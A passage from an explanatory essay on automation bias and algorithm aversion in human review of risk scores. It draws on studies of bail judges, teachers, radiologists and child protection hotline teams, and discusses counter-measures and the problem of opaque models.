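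| Follows the tool when it is right (160 cases) | 152 (95%) | 128 (80%) | 160 (100%) |
| Follows the tool when it is wrong (40 cases) | 8 (20%) | 32 (80%) | 40 (100%) |
| Overall agreement | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 184 | 136 | 160 |

Reviewers A and B agree with the tool equally often, but only A can tell when it is wrong. C repeats all of the tool's mistakes but still makes more correct decisions than B. A manager who looked only at agreement rates would treat A and B alike and worry most about C.

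Even C might have made some of her 40 mistakes without the tool. Similarly, a quarter of the pilots with the traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine, so the automated advice accounts for about 50 percentage points of the 75% error rate among pilots who had it.

Risk scores are harder to test in this way because a single prediction is rarely plainly right or wrong, so researchers either plant a mistake that the reviewer could detect, or measure accuracy across many predictions.

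People can also trust a tool too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) used the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to discount or avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it clearly outperforms human judgement. The same person can shift between trusting a tool too much and too little. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Trust tends to fall once users see an aid's mistakes. In that study, however, it rose again when the researchers explained why the aid might err, even though participants knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

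### What is wrong with deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which someone follows an output without looking at the evidence against it, from strong automation bias, in which they look at that evidence and follow the output anyway. They regard the weak kind as negligence when the stakes are high. For example, a judge who never opens the file has not taken the care the defendant is entitled to expect.

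The strong kind is harder to condemn, because a doctor who is unsure of her own view and knows that the software is usually right may be rational to defer to it. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that whether someone trusts a system too much depends on how reliable the system is, not on how confident she is in her own view. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. An AI system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with this kind of income, but he defers because the system has generally served him well.

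This example is convincing because the officer has a specific reason to distrust this score. It doesn't show that a reviewer with only a vague doubt should trust her own judgement over a tool that usually predicts better than she does. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on a task they cannot check.

They also argue that a person who acts against her own judgement in this way is not acting autonomously, though they concede that this is clearest when she was already confident in that judgement. I think their moral objection is stronger. Someone who makes a grave decision about another person owes him reasons that concern his case, and the system's usual reliability is only a reason to trust the system in general. A judge can give such reasons and still follow the score, provided she has considered whether anything about the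 defendant makes it misleading.

### What the experiments found

Green and Chen's 2019 experiment is sometimes a source of confusion, because it found both that a score helped people and that they used it badly. They recruited 554 people online, and each predicted the chance that 25 real defendants would miss court or be arrested if released. Some saw only a short profile, and others also saw the score from a model about as accurate as the PSA. Each prediction earned

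1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if he didn't. A prediction of 50% therefore always earns 0.75, and a confident, correct one earns close to 1.

| | People without the score | People with the score | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

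Seeing the score closed nearly 60% of the accuracy gap between unaided people and the tool. But only 24% of those who saw the score did better than the tool, and the few who said they had followed it completely did best. By this measure, most participants relied on the tool too little.

The differences are also modest. About 30% of the released defendants in the wider dataset broke the terms of their release. If the rate was the same in the experiment, someone who answered "30%" every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant who had the score.

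Participants were also poor judges of when to trust the tool. Their ratings of its accuracy had no relation to how well it had done on their 25 cases, though this is a demanding test because luck matters a great deal in so few cases. They also tended to count convictions twice, raising their estimates above the score for defendants with more convictions, although the score already took these into account. When the score was higher than the average unaided prediction, seeing it raised predictions 68% of the way to the score for black defendants and 54% for white defendants.

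Research with professionals more often finds them following wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues showed in 2023 that false suggestions from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. The least experienced were more likely to follow the suggestions, but experience doesn't always protect people. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

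In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI help. Jovchevski and colleagues use this experiment as their main example of strong automation bias. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

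The 7% is a share of all estimates, so it doesn't measure how often the experts followed the AI when it was wrong. A rule against changing one's mind would be a poor remedy, because it would also have prevented the 29 improvements.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found the opposite tendency in professional radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight. This was part of the reason the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If the AI and the radiologist both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be. A radiologist who overlooks this can give the AI too little weight in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with her.

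*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments with professionals, a preregistered study of 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, because the student had either four correct answers and deserved 8, or one and deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to an AI system or to a colleague, and asked each teacher for their own mark.

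When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers ended up about 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, its supposed source made no significant difference.

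The label's effect is therefore real but small compared with the errors teachers left under either label. A teacher who kept the harsh mark would have been 3 points off, so on average teachers corrected about half of the mistake. The experiment had no group that saw no proposed mark, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. The task was also unusually easy, since teachers only had to count the correct answers. In real marking, they might defer to the proposed mark either more or less than they did here.

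Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. This explanation is shaky because the teachers in their study rated the human grader's ability higher in both versions, and gave these ratings only after giving their marks. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*) that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant. So asking staff whether they trust a tool may reveal little about whether they check it.

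### Why courts look different

Court studies have found little sign of over-reliance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest judges use risk tools as mental shortcuts. Judges often override the tools, and in Virginia the scores lost influence over time.

Laboratory and court findings differ partly because researchers can measure different things in each setting. In a simulator, they can plant a wrong output and see who follows it. Court records show only whether the judge and the tool agreed, so a judge who missed the clerk's mistake would look the same as one who checked the file and found the score sound. A judge who overrides half of the recommendations to detain could still accept the other half without reading anything. The court evidence gives good reason to doubt that judges follow tools blindly, but it shows much less about whether they catch particular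 errors.

The task also affects how often reviewers override a tool. A pathologist and her software are both trying to answer the same factual question, whereas a judge may accept a prediction and still reject the recommendation because she gives more weight to liberty. Such overrides are common, but they don't show that she examined the prediction carefully.

Higher stakes can make reviewers rely on a score less or more. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment could earn a bonus of up to $2, which gave them little reason to think hard about a case. A judge has more reason to, because she has a defendant in front of her and a reputation to protect. But she may also find it safest to agree with a recommendation to detain, particularly before an election.

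I suspect independence explains more. Judges rarely have a supervisor who reviews each decision. Immigration officers do, and they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. In one survey, many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk tools were reliable but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the professional risk of a decision. Jovchevski and colleagues, who cite the survey, classify this as institutional pressure rather than automation bias. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy.

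Judges also get one-sided feedback, because the mistakes they hear about are releases that went badly, including some releases of people with low scores. After a few years this could lead to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on the tool, at least when it recommends release. Most laboratory participants don't use a tool for long enough to become disillusioned with it.

### Counter-measures

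The simplest counter-measure is for the reviewer to record her own judgement before she sees the score. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this in a second online experiment in 2019, with 1,156 people predicting behaviour on bail and 732 predicting whether borrowers would repay loans. Some participants had no score and others saw it in one of five ways:

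- as a plain number,
- already filled in as the default answer,
- after making their own prediction, which they could then revise,
- with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it,
- with the actual outcome shown after each prediction.

Participants were most accurate in both settings when they made their own prediction before seeing the score. Every other version except the one with feedback on outcomes also beat having no score. Single outcomes may have misled people, since a sound prediction of 20% looks wrong whenever the event happens. But none of the versions led participants to rely on the tool more when it was accurate and less when it wasn't.

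Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score should reduce anchoring and make them look at the case. It can't prevent strong automation bias. The pathologists abandoned correct assessments they had already made, for example. But it does leave a record of what the score changed. It also doesn't help when staff use the score to choose which cases to review, because a case manager who gets a weekly list of high-risk patients has no chance to judge the patients who aren't on it.

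Jovchevski and colleagues propose forcing the reviewer to reflect on the system's output. A "reflection machine" would present her with questions about why the system might have produced that output or what it might have overlooked. A "defeater" would show her evidence against it. For a bail score, that evidence might be that an out-of-state record is incomplete or that a missed hearing happened while the defendant was in hospital. The researchers defend these ideas mainly by argument, and they admit that too many prompts could overload people or become a formality. Explanations of the output are not a safe substitute, because in several studies they cite, explanations did not reliably stop people accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more.

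Another option is to require written reasons for agreeing with a score as well as for overriding it. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, and Jovchevski and colleagues argue that extensive demands of this kind make the output the standard against which people must defend their judgement. Requiring reasons for both would remove that imbalance. The nearest experimental support is from Skitka and colleagues, who found that people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding them accountable for a different part of the task didn't help. Having the reviewer answer "What in the file supports this score?" is therefore more promising than having her confirm that she has considered the score, although she could still copy the same sentence into every case.

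In an earlier version of their radiology paper, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) argue that unless radiologists can correct their mistakes in using AI, it is usually best to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance. That may work for a scan whose answer can be checked, but it suits a bail hearing much less, because the judge has to decide what risk is acceptable as well as how large it is.

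Agencies could also audit a sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the tool. In the invented example, A and B each agreed with the tool 160 times, but A was wrong in 8 of those cases and B in 32. An auditor who checked 40 agreements from each would expect to find about two mistakes by A and eight by B. She would miss all of these mistakes if she checked only overrides, as the auditors of the US immigration agency did when they sampled releases that went against the tool's advice.

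An auditor of risk decisions can check whether the facts behind a score matched the file and whether the reviewer noticed any mismatch, even though she usually can't tell whether a single prediction was right. An agency could also plant such mistakes in training cases, much as the researchers did with the Greek teachers, and see who catches them without putting a real defendant or patient at risk.

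## Learned risk scores at child protection hotlines

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, mistakes of this kind got into real cases by accident. Staff at the county's child protection hotline began using a risk score in August 2016. Until February 2019, a software fault made some scores wrong. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the records the scores came from.

Allegheny's tool also differs from a points table like the PSA because its developers fitted a statistical model to hundreds of facts from past cases, too many to add up on paper. Several other US counties have added a similar learned score to a decision their staff were already making. Researchers have transcribed staff meetings, analysed the Allegheny fault and run a randomised trial using hospital records, so the evidence about what such a score adds to professional judgement is unusually good.

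### From a phone call to a decision

Most reports come from people whom the law requires to report suspected abuse or neglect, such as teachers, doctors and police officers. A hotline worker writes down the allegation. The agency then either screens the report in and sends an investigator to visit the family, or screens it out, and the family often never learns that anyone reported it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) puts the number of such calls at four million a year in the United States. Agencies don't have enough staff to investigate them all.

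In Allegheny, a single call screener recommends what to do. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) reports that the screener spends 25 to 35 minutes taking the call, gathering information and writing a report for the supervisor. The Colorado counties in these studies use teams. In the county Grimon and Mills studied, about five social workers meet the next weekday morning, read out the allegation, look up the family's history and talk until they agree.

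Wrongly screening out a report can leave a child with someone who is hurting them, and wrongly screening one in puts a family through an intrusive investigation for nothing. As with bail, the first mistake is far more visible. But researchers can follow the children on both sides of the decision, because a child can end up in hospital whether or not anyone investigates, whereas a jailed defendant can't miss court. An investigation may itself have protected some of the children who were screened in, though.

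### What goes into the score

The Colorado tools predict the chance, *p*, that a child will be removed to foster care within two years. They use a penalised logistic regression, which has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a fact about the child or household, such as the number of earlier reports, and each *b* is its weight. The fitting procedure finds weights that match past cases well, but it adds a penalty for each weight in proportion to its size. As a result, facts that add little to the prediction get a weight of exactly zero. In Grimon and Mills's county, the developers started with several hundred facts, excluding race, and about 500,000 child records from reports made between 2010 and 2014. The model has an AUC of 0.76, and most of its predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection.

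The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 by ranking children into twenty bands. The bands are unevenly spaced in risk. A score of 1 means a chance of removal below 0.5%, a 15 means 14%, and a 20 means 48%. Someone who hears "15 out of 20" could easily imagine a much higher risk than one in seven. The screen showed the percentages too, but the workers seem to have discussed only the 1–20 score.

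The score does not take the new allegation into account. If a teacher reports clear signs of sexual abuse in a child whose family has no record, the child may get a low score even though state law requires an investigation. Another child may score 19 because of a long family history, even if the new complaint describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect. In the notation from earlier, the family's past is *X* and the allegation belongs to *U*, so the reviewers have important private information in every case.

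Allegheny's tool uses two models, one to predict removal from home and one to predict another report to the hotline, and draws on criminal justice and behavioural health records as well. The screener sees the highest score from either model for any child in the report. In the years that researchers have studied, a removal score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory screen-in", a recommendation that the screener could override only with a supervisor's approval.

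### When the scores were wrong

The Allegheny fault mostly replaced facts about a family with zeros, so wrong scores tended to be too low. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or close. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners did. Its data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and exclude reports the county was legally required to investigate.

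Screeners often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in (sent for investigation) nearly 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the rest. They seem to have had good reason, because among the reports screened in from that range, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

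They were less successful when the displayed score was too high. Screeners sent reports for investigation 66% of the time when they were marked as mandatory, and 57% of the time when the fault had marked them wrongly. The 57% is still well above the overall rate of about 45%, although many of the wrongly marked reports probably had correct scores just below 18. At lower displayed scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that screeners discounted overestimates.

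The result is good evidence against automation bias at this hotline, but it doesn't show that screeners spotted errors in the scores. Screeners who read the records and never looked at the score would produce much the same pattern, because the correct score is calculated from those records.

Screeners still investigated more of the reports that should have been mandatory, sending 71% for investigation after the tool arrived, up from 58% before. The later share was about the same whatever score the fault had produced, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed scores had caused the whole increase, reports with badly understated scores should not have shown it. Having a tool based on family history may have led screeners to read that history more carefully, which would help explain the increase. De-Arteaga and colleagues didn't test this, but it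 fits what Grimon and Mills later found in Colorado.

De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether screeners could compensate for the fault only because they had learned the job without a score. If so, the protection would disappear as they retired. Cheng and Chouldechova examined this using data up to the end of 2019. They counted screeners as senior if they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 after, and as junior if they had started after it arrived and handled at least 300. Senior screeners sent more reports for investigation, even when the score and other details of the case were the same, and junior screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that senior screeners were better at compensating for wrong scores. That is mildly reassuring, as long as new staff continue to learn how to read the records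 themselves.

### The Colorado trial

Allegheny's data can show whether screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, but not whether the tool made children safer. Grimon and Mills tested this in a randomised trial from November 2020 to March 2022, with 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Each household was randomly assigned to one of two groups when it was first reported. Teams could see the scores for children in one group every time those children were reported, but never for children in the other. Teams didn't have to look at the scores, but their notes mention the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

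Grimon and Mills used hospital records from across the state to measure harm independently of the agency's own decisions. They counted six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment and combined them into an index. The table gives the main results. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if access to the score had no effect.

| Outcome, from 30 days after the report | Without the score | Change with access | p-value |
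|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per child | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits with a confirmed maltreatment code, per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Harm index | 0 (the reference) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |

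The 21% fall in injuries narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance, while the index narrowly meets it. Grimon and Mills had registered the index's six components in advance, but not the method of combining them or the analysis of the worst 1%. The trial also belongs to a research programme led partly by one of the tool's developers. The effect may still be real, but another trial would be very valuable.

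Two findings also give good reason to believe the result. First, all six components fell. Second, for 11% of the children whose scores should have been visible, the team tried to look but the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as children in the group without scores, as we would expect if seeing the scores helped.

Surprisingly, the score helped even though teams with access to it did not investigate more families overall or more high-scoring children. Teams with and without access were both about as likely to investigate a child with a high score as one with a low score. This is partly because the allegation often determines whether there is an investigation, and partly because many high-scoring children had been investigated recently. Among children with the highest score, 30% had been investigated in the previous year.

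Teams with access to the score chose better among children with the same score. Random assignment gave the two groups the same mix of risk at the start, so if the children whom one group's teams screened out had fewer harmful hospital visits, those teams must have sent more of the endangered children for investigation. The index of harmful hospital visits was 0.06 standard deviations lower among screened-out children when teams had access (p about 0.07). Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when they did not.

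Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. Teams with access to the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The teams seem to have paid more attention to whether something had changed in a family with a long record, which they could not learn from the score. The shift was small. A model trained to predict whether a team had access to the score from the topics in its notes did only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55.

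Nearly all the benefit came from difficult cases, identified by a question mark or a word like "unclear" in the child's notes. The harm index fell by roughly 0.1 standard deviations for these children, who made up about half of the total, and did not fall for the rest. Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history freed workers to think about the current allegation. They can't rule out that any number on the screen would have worked as a reminder to consider the history.

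### Could the score have decided alone?

Since the score predicts harm, an agency could skip the discussion and investigate the highest-scoring children. The trial could not test such a rule, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others, regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead estimated the best results such a rule could have achieved.

The researchers took the children whose scores the teams never saw, ranked them by score, and supposed that the agency had investigated the top 30%, the share it actually investigated. Each child then falls into one of four groups.

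| What the team did | What the rule would have done | Outcome used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | The real outcome |
| Screened out | Screen out | The real outcome |
| Investigated | Screen out | The real outcome, as if losing the investigation did no harm |
| Screened out | Investigate | The real outcome, improved by an assumed benefit *R* |

The third row is generous to the rule, because some of those children were probably safer for having been investigated. In the fourth row, a child whose harm index was really *y* gets

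max(*y* − *R*, *H*),

where *H* is the index for a child with no harmful hospital visits at all. Nobody knows the true *R*, so Grimon and Mills tried a range of values.

For any *R* below one standard deviation, children did better under teams that had the score than under this best case for the rule, though the difference was not statistically significant. A benefit of one standard deviation would be very large, about twice the gap in the index between children who went into foster care and those who didn't.

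This is the best evidence so far that a reviewer with a score can do better than either alone. The evidence is stronger for the comparison with teams that had no score, because that comparison was randomised. The comparison with the score alone rests on a simulation, which found that reviewers with the score did at least as well under assumptions that favour the score alone. The score also came from a model that did not use the allegation. A model that did might perform much better, and Grimon and Mills's estimate doesn't cover that case.

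They also considered a milder rule that would require the agency to investigate every child with a very high score, as Allegheny's mandatory screen-ins were meant to do. Teams without access to the score missed children whom this rule would have caught. Among the children these teams screened out, those who scored 20 had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1. Teams that saw the score had therefore already achieved most of what the rule could have added, without investigating everyone who scored 20.

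This is better than the performance of most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied, whose overrides usually did worse than their tool. One likely reason is that the child protection team has a fresh allegation describing what just happened to the child, whereas a bail judge often has little useful information beyond the record.

### How firm the equity results are

In Grimon and Mills's trial, girls and Black, Hispanic and low-income children had worse outcomes than other children when teams had no risk score. Giving teams access to the score shrank those gaps by an estimated 50% to 80%. Critics worry that a model trained on an agency's past decisions will repeat its biases, but Grimon and Mills found no sign of this.

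None of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, but Grimon and Mills traced it to a software problem and withdrew it. They now argue more modestly that a policymaker who started with no idea whether the tool would widen or narrow the gaps should be mostly persuaded by the data that it did not widen them by ethnicity, sex or income.

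The result on race is more striking but rests on very few children. When teams couldn't see the score, they were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar score. When they could see it, the gap almost disappeared. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and splitting them by score and access leaves little more than 20 in some groups. A reduction in the gap is plausible, since a low score gives a team a reason to question a stereotype, but we shouldn't put much weight on its size.

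The simulation partly supports keeping a human in charge. Using the score alone to decide whom to investigate would have led to the selection of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the unaided teams selected, without a corresponding gain in the children's safety. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations narrowed slightly after the county adopted the tool, and that screeners were no more willing to override mandatory screen-ins in richer neighbourhoods than in poorer ones.

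### Where the score seemed to change little

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings covered 207 reports, some of which came with a score from a tool much like the one in the trial. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report and looked at the score only after reaching an initial view.

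When the score supported the team's decision, the workers noted it and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned it. Scores in the middle frustrated them. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called middling scores "useless". Their complaint is understandable, because they had to say yes or no. But a score of 8, which got a similar reaction, meant that the child had less than a 5% chance of removal within two years. If the team had discussed that percentage, it might have sounded like a reason to screen out.

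Workers talked most about scores that surprised them, and they usually explained these scores away. Some of their explanations were sound. For example, they pointed out that the tool had no data on a recent divorce or a new injury, and that a family with a high score might already have a social worker. Other explanations were guesses. For instance, workers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records. Some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials.

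Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both from screening out to taking action, after scores of 16 and 20. Across the reports, scores and decisions were not significantly related. In one meeting, workers worried that a supervisor might overturn their decision to screen out "because of the score", the same fear of blame that probation officers described. But the teams didn't seem to resent the tool or see it as a threat to their authority. They treated the score as one more thing to discuss, usually after everything else.

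The transcripts come from the first months of the tool's use, and the workers knew that researchers were recording them. The recordings were part of a larger randomised trial in the county. The trial found small changes in investigation rates and slightly shorter discussions. However, the pandemic disrupted the trial, and it could not reliably detect effects on children.

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk children and to send more cases to a less formal type of assessment, but it made no difference for high-risk children. The effects were modest at first and shrank over time, even though teams seemed to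 be consulting the score more often. Teams may have learned from the score, or they may have begun to disregard it.

These findings are tentative. Haim and Vaithianathan say they compared the gap between morning and afternoon decisions before and after the tool's introduction, but they acknowledge that unreliable timestamps prevented them from telling the two kinds of meeting apart in the earlier period. They therefore can't show that the gap was new. Vaithianathan also develops tools of this kind, though a developer would be unlikely to want to find that their effects fade.

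They argue that a policy based on the score would have performed better than the workers, and suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk report unless the team gives reasons not to. They measure performance by whether the child was later removed from home. Removal is the outcome the model was trained to predict, and it depends partly on whom the agency investigates. Grimon and Mills, using hospital records, found that such a rule would bring little benefit.

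Tools used later, during investigations, also seem to have small effects. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) examined 121 counties in eight states and found that using such tools reduced confirmed cases of maltreatment by about 1%.

### Why the results differ

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Eiermann and colleagues found that decisions did not follow the score. Grimon and Mills found the same, but they also had hospital records, which showed that children benefited. Without those records, their trial would have looked like another case of workers ignoring a tool. Children in Douglas County may have benefited in the same way without anyone being able to detect it, though it would be rash to assume so.

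The counties also differed in when teams saw the score. In the trial, teams saw it after hearing the allegation and before deliberating, whereas teams in Douglas County deliberated first. Seeing the score late protects a team from anchoring, and Green and Chen's online participants predicted most accurately when they had to make their own prediction before seeing a score. But a score shown after the discussion can't prompt the team to ask what has changed in the family. If that prompt is what helped in the trial, deliberating first may make the score less useful. Nobody has compared the two orders directly at a hotline.

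How well workers understand what the score leaves out also matters. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool summarised a family's history and did not measure every kind of future risk, so they knew what they had to supply themselves. Workers in Douglas County had been told the same in training, but some misunderstood which records the tool used. A worker who is wrong about the inputs can discount a score for something the tool has already taken into account, or dismiss it for a bad reason.

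Group discussion is a less convincing explanation. Grimon and Mills think it helped, and they found larger gains in equity on some measures when teams were bigger. But Douglas County also used teams, and Allegheny's screeners compensated for wrong scores without working in teams.

Limited capacity probably helped everywhere. A judge who fears blame can detain more people until the jail is full, but hotline staff have much less room to investigate more families. In both Allegheny and the trial county, the share of reports investigated stayed the same after the score was introduced, so anyone who investigated one more family out of caution had to pass over another. With that share fixed, a score can improve decisions only by changing which families get a visit.

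The workers in these studies did not know why a child had received a particular score. The trial county's tool gave no reasons, and its developers agreed with the county not to disclose which facts had nonzero weights in the model. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that if Allegheny's screeners had seen the inputs, they might have noticed the values wrongly recorded as zero, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the records.

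Even so, the Colorado model was only mildly opaque. It is a weighted sum, so its developers could see what each fact contributed. The full list of candidate facts was public, and workers could look up nearly all of them. Workers could also accurately describe the tool in one sentence, as a summary of the family's past. The Colorado results therefore provide little evidence about models that nobody can inspect. A reviewer using such a model may not know which information the score already includes and which she needs to add.

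## What changes when the model cannot be inspected

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why reviewers may be unable to inspect a model, each of which calls for a different remedy. The owner may keep the model secret, the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, or the reviewer may lack the training to read it.

### Secret, complex or unreadable

COMPAS, the commercial tool used in US courts, is hard to inspect mainly because its owner, Equivant, publishes little about how it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, like the regression behind Colorado's hotline scores. If this is right, Equivant could make COMPAS far easier to inspect by publishing its items and weights.

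Publishing the model would help much less with a random forest, which is made of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone was under 18 at first arrest, until it reaches a prediction. The developers fit each tree to a different random sample of past cases, and the forest predicts whatever most of its trees predict. Anyone could follow a single tree, but a man's record takes a different path through each one, and a missed court date might raise his risk in some trees and make no difference in others.

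Neural networks that read X-rays are even harder to inspect. Their inputs are the brightness values of individual pixels, so a radiologist cannot look up an item such as "shadow on the left lung".

A simple formula can also be opaque to the person using it. Many social workers couldn't work out what a logistic regression implies for a particular child even if they could see every weight. Training or a better display would help them, but neither would make a random forest of several hundred trees readable.

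### What the reviewer loses

The judge can see from the PSA printout which facts the tool used about the man arrested for theft, including his pending charge and missed hearing. She can also see what it left out, such as his new job, so she knows when she might have grounds for an override. The printout gives her a reason she can put on the record, and his lawyer can redo the sum to check for mistakes. A complex model affects each of these uses differently, even when nobody is keeping it secret.

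| Function | PSA | Random forest using criminal records | Neural network using images |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was considered | Nine facts and their points | A list of inputs, but not how each one counted in this case | The image, but not which features of it mattered |
| What was left out | Anything not on the list | Anything not on the list, unless another input stands in for it | Anything outside the image, but possibly things within it too |
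| A reason to record | The facts that earned points | That the score was high | That the score was high |
| A check by outsiders | Redo the sum | Rerun the model, or test it on many cases | Rerun the model, or test it on many cases |

The second row matters most for overrides. A reviewer adds something when she has information the score doesn't already use. She can see at a glance whether the PSA uses a fact, but with a large model she often can't tell. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers contributed more profit beyond the recommendations when they collected and used soft information, meaning facts about a business that are hard to record as data, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to the algorithm.

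So private information can still be useful alongside a very complicated model. But *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a set of slides on the same research, reports that the lender's model has 20,000 variables, and suggests that the officers' information adds less as the model uses more of them. One of those variables may already track what an officer noticed. If she is impressed by a shop's loyal customers, she may be unable to tell whether the score already reflects their loyalty through the shop's payments. She could count it twice, or ignore it because she wrongly assumes that the score includes it.

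When a model cannot be inspected, a professional who relies on its score can't record the reasons behind it. A judge who writes "the model rated him high risk" instead of "he missed a hearing last year" has named her source but given no fact about the defendant that his lawyer can dispute.

### Radiologists and predictions they cannot take apart

Medicine has the best evidence on how professionals combine their own judgement with an opaque prediction. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. They asked 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. A neural network trained on about 250,000 X-rays supplied a probability for each possible condition. Every radiologist worked with the image alone, with the network's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The researchers compared the radiologists'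 answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The network was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Clinical history, which the network did not have, did improve them. The average for the AI combines two opposite effects, since highly certain predictions improved diagnoses and uncertain ones worsened them. Predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure, but worsened the diagnoses of those who were confident.

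Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight still gains from a useful prediction, though less than she could, so that mistake alone can't explain the harm. She can end up worse off if she also treats the prediction as independent of what she has seen for herself.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients who have it as in those who don't. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by four gives 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The network then reports a finding that is also four times as common in patients with the condition. If that finding is based on separate evidence, she should multiply by four again, which gives 16 to 9, or 64%. If it is based on the same shadow, she should stay at 31%. She can't choose between the two figures without some idea of what the network's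 finding is based on.

Opacity is therefore a plausible cause of the radiologists' mistakes, but the experiment had no inspectable model for comparison. Green and Chen's online participants made the same mistake with simpler material, counting convictions twice when they had only a short profile and a score to combine.

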